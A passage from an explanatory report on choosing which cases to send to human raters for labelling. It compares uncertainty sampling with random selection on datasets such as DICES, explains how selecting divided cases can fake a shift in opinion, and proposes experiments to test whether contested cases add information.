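| Tweets about care | Random | 79.0 | 0.037 | 0.2% |
| Tweets about care | Uncertainty | 79.4 | 0.037 | 12.7% |
| Dehumanising comments | Random | 32.8 | 0.077 | 60.1% |
| Dehumanising comments | Uncertainty | 33.3 | 0.080 | 24.7% |

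The 13-point gap on DICES is weak evidence against uncertainty sampling, because by then both models had trained on about 99.9% of the labels, and so on almost the same data. The gap probably comes from the order of training or from chance, since each test set had only about 99 conversations. The models' distribution errors were almost equal, which also suggests that they had learned much the same thing. When many conversations are close to evenly split, small changes in a model's predictions can flip its majority answers without changing the predicted proportions much.

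On the other datasets, the two methods scored about the same. Uncertainty sampling needed fewer labels than random choice on the tweets but more on the comments. In one sign of the trap that the theory predicts, uncertainty sampling on the tweets at first made the model worse at predicting individual raters in runs that collected one label at a time. Van der Meer and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm requesting more labels for tweets on which the raters' differences were irreconcilable.

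On DICES, the choice of raters mattered more than the choice of conversations. Collecting one label at a time from a randomly chosen rater used 37% fewer labels than collecting them all, with a slightly lower distribution error. Another rule, which picked the rater least like the others available, cut the error for the tenth of raters whom the model served worst from 0.453 to 0.370, but raised the overall distribution error from 0.100 to 0.142. It also made people seem more divided than they were. By the end, only 17% of conversations had about the right level of disagreement in the collected labels, compared with 64% when the raters were random.

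All these models were versions of BERT, a family of language models far smaller than today's. A larger model may already predict the clear cases well, which would leave contested cases as the main ones worth labelling. Or it may learn so much from a few random cases that how the cases are chosen hardly matters.

The best cases to choose may also depend on the labelling budget. Shafir and colleagues report that in image labelling, uncertainty-based methods work best with hundreds of labelled examples per category. With only a few, choosing typical examples works better, and a method that doesn't suit the budget can do worse than random choice. Their own method for noisy labels chooses typical images and checks each new label against models trained on the other labels. If a label looks wrong, the method requests a label for a similar image instead of asking about the same one again. This improved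 results on several image benchmarks. A developer could likewise replace a contested moral case with a similar one, but this risks discarding a firm minority view.

### An apparent change of opinion caused by selection

The regression to the mean that affected the Estonian texts can also make opinion seem to shift in one direction. Suppose that 70% of people would say yes to every case in a large pool, and that five raters label each one. By chance, 31% of the cases will get three yes answers and two no answers, and 13% will get two yes answers and three no answers. An algorithm that looks for divided cases will pick these 44%. Their average recorded share of yes answers is

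(0.31 × 60% + 0.13 × 40%) / 0.44 ≈ 54%

If five new raters judge the selected cases, they will say yes 70% of the time on average, so opinion will appear to have moved by 16 points. The majority answer will change on about 37% of the selected cases, compared with 27% of cases chosen at random.

This could easily mislead a developer who has revised the model between the two rounds. If the revised model outputs yes more often, people will seem to have moved toward its answers. Pooling the old and new labels would still give an average of 62%, which is 8 points too low. The same bias can arise when an algorithm selects cases by the model's uncertainty, if the model learned that uncertainty from the same labels.

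To detect this, the developer should also relabel a random sample of the cases that the algorithm did not select. In this example, the recorded share for the unselected cases will fall from 83% to 70%, while the share for the selected cases rises from 54% to 70%. The average, weighted by each group's size in the pool, is 70% in both rounds, so opinion did not shift. If opinion had moved to 75%, both groups would average 75% in the second round, and the weighted average would rise by 5 points.

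Asking some of the original raters again helps explain why the selected cases looked so divided. The table shows the expected share of yes answers on those cases in the second round, for three populations that would each say yes 70% of the time overall. In the middle row, each person leans toward one answer and gives it 80% of the time.

| Population | Same raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone firm | 54% | 70% |
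| Everyone leaning | 66% | 70% |
| Everyone wavering | 70% | 70% |

If people's judgments are firm, the original split depended on which five people answered, so the same five will repeat it. If everyone wavers, the split depended on the answers they happened to give that day, and the same five will be no more divided than new people. A developer who asks only new raters would see 70% in every row.

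### Testing whether contested cases add information

To test whether contested cases are worth choosing, a developer could train copies of the same model on three sets of fresh labels, one for contested cases picked by the algorithm, one for settled cases, and one for cases drawn at random. Each set should take raters the same amount of time, since contested cases may take longer to judge. Settled cases could plausibly help the model as much as contested ones, or more. Vembu and Zilles recommend teaching a model easy cases first, and prove that this can lower the maximum number of mistakes a simple linear learner makes.

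The developer would then test all three models on a separate random sample of cases, judged by people who had labelled none of the training data. Contested cases add information if the model trained on them predicts these judgments better than the other two. Better predictions on only the selected cases wouldn't show this, because a model can improve there by learning the peculiarities of those cases or of the people who labelled them.

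Suppose a model trained on contested cases and one trained on random cases make different predictions for 10% of the test judgments, and the first is right on 6% and the second on the remaining 4%. The developer would need about 1,960 independent judgments to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, which would take raters less than five hours in total at 8.5 seconds each. The developer should also train each model several times, since the DICES results show how much scores can differ between models trained on almost the same labels.

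To test whether the unstable answers helped, the developer should ask some raters to judge the selected cases several times. It could then retrain the model twice, once without the cases on which those raters changed their answers, and once without an equal number of contested cases on which their answers stayed the same. If predictions get worse only when the stable cases are removed, the benefit came from firm disagreements between raters, and the developer could stop paying for labels on the unstable cases.
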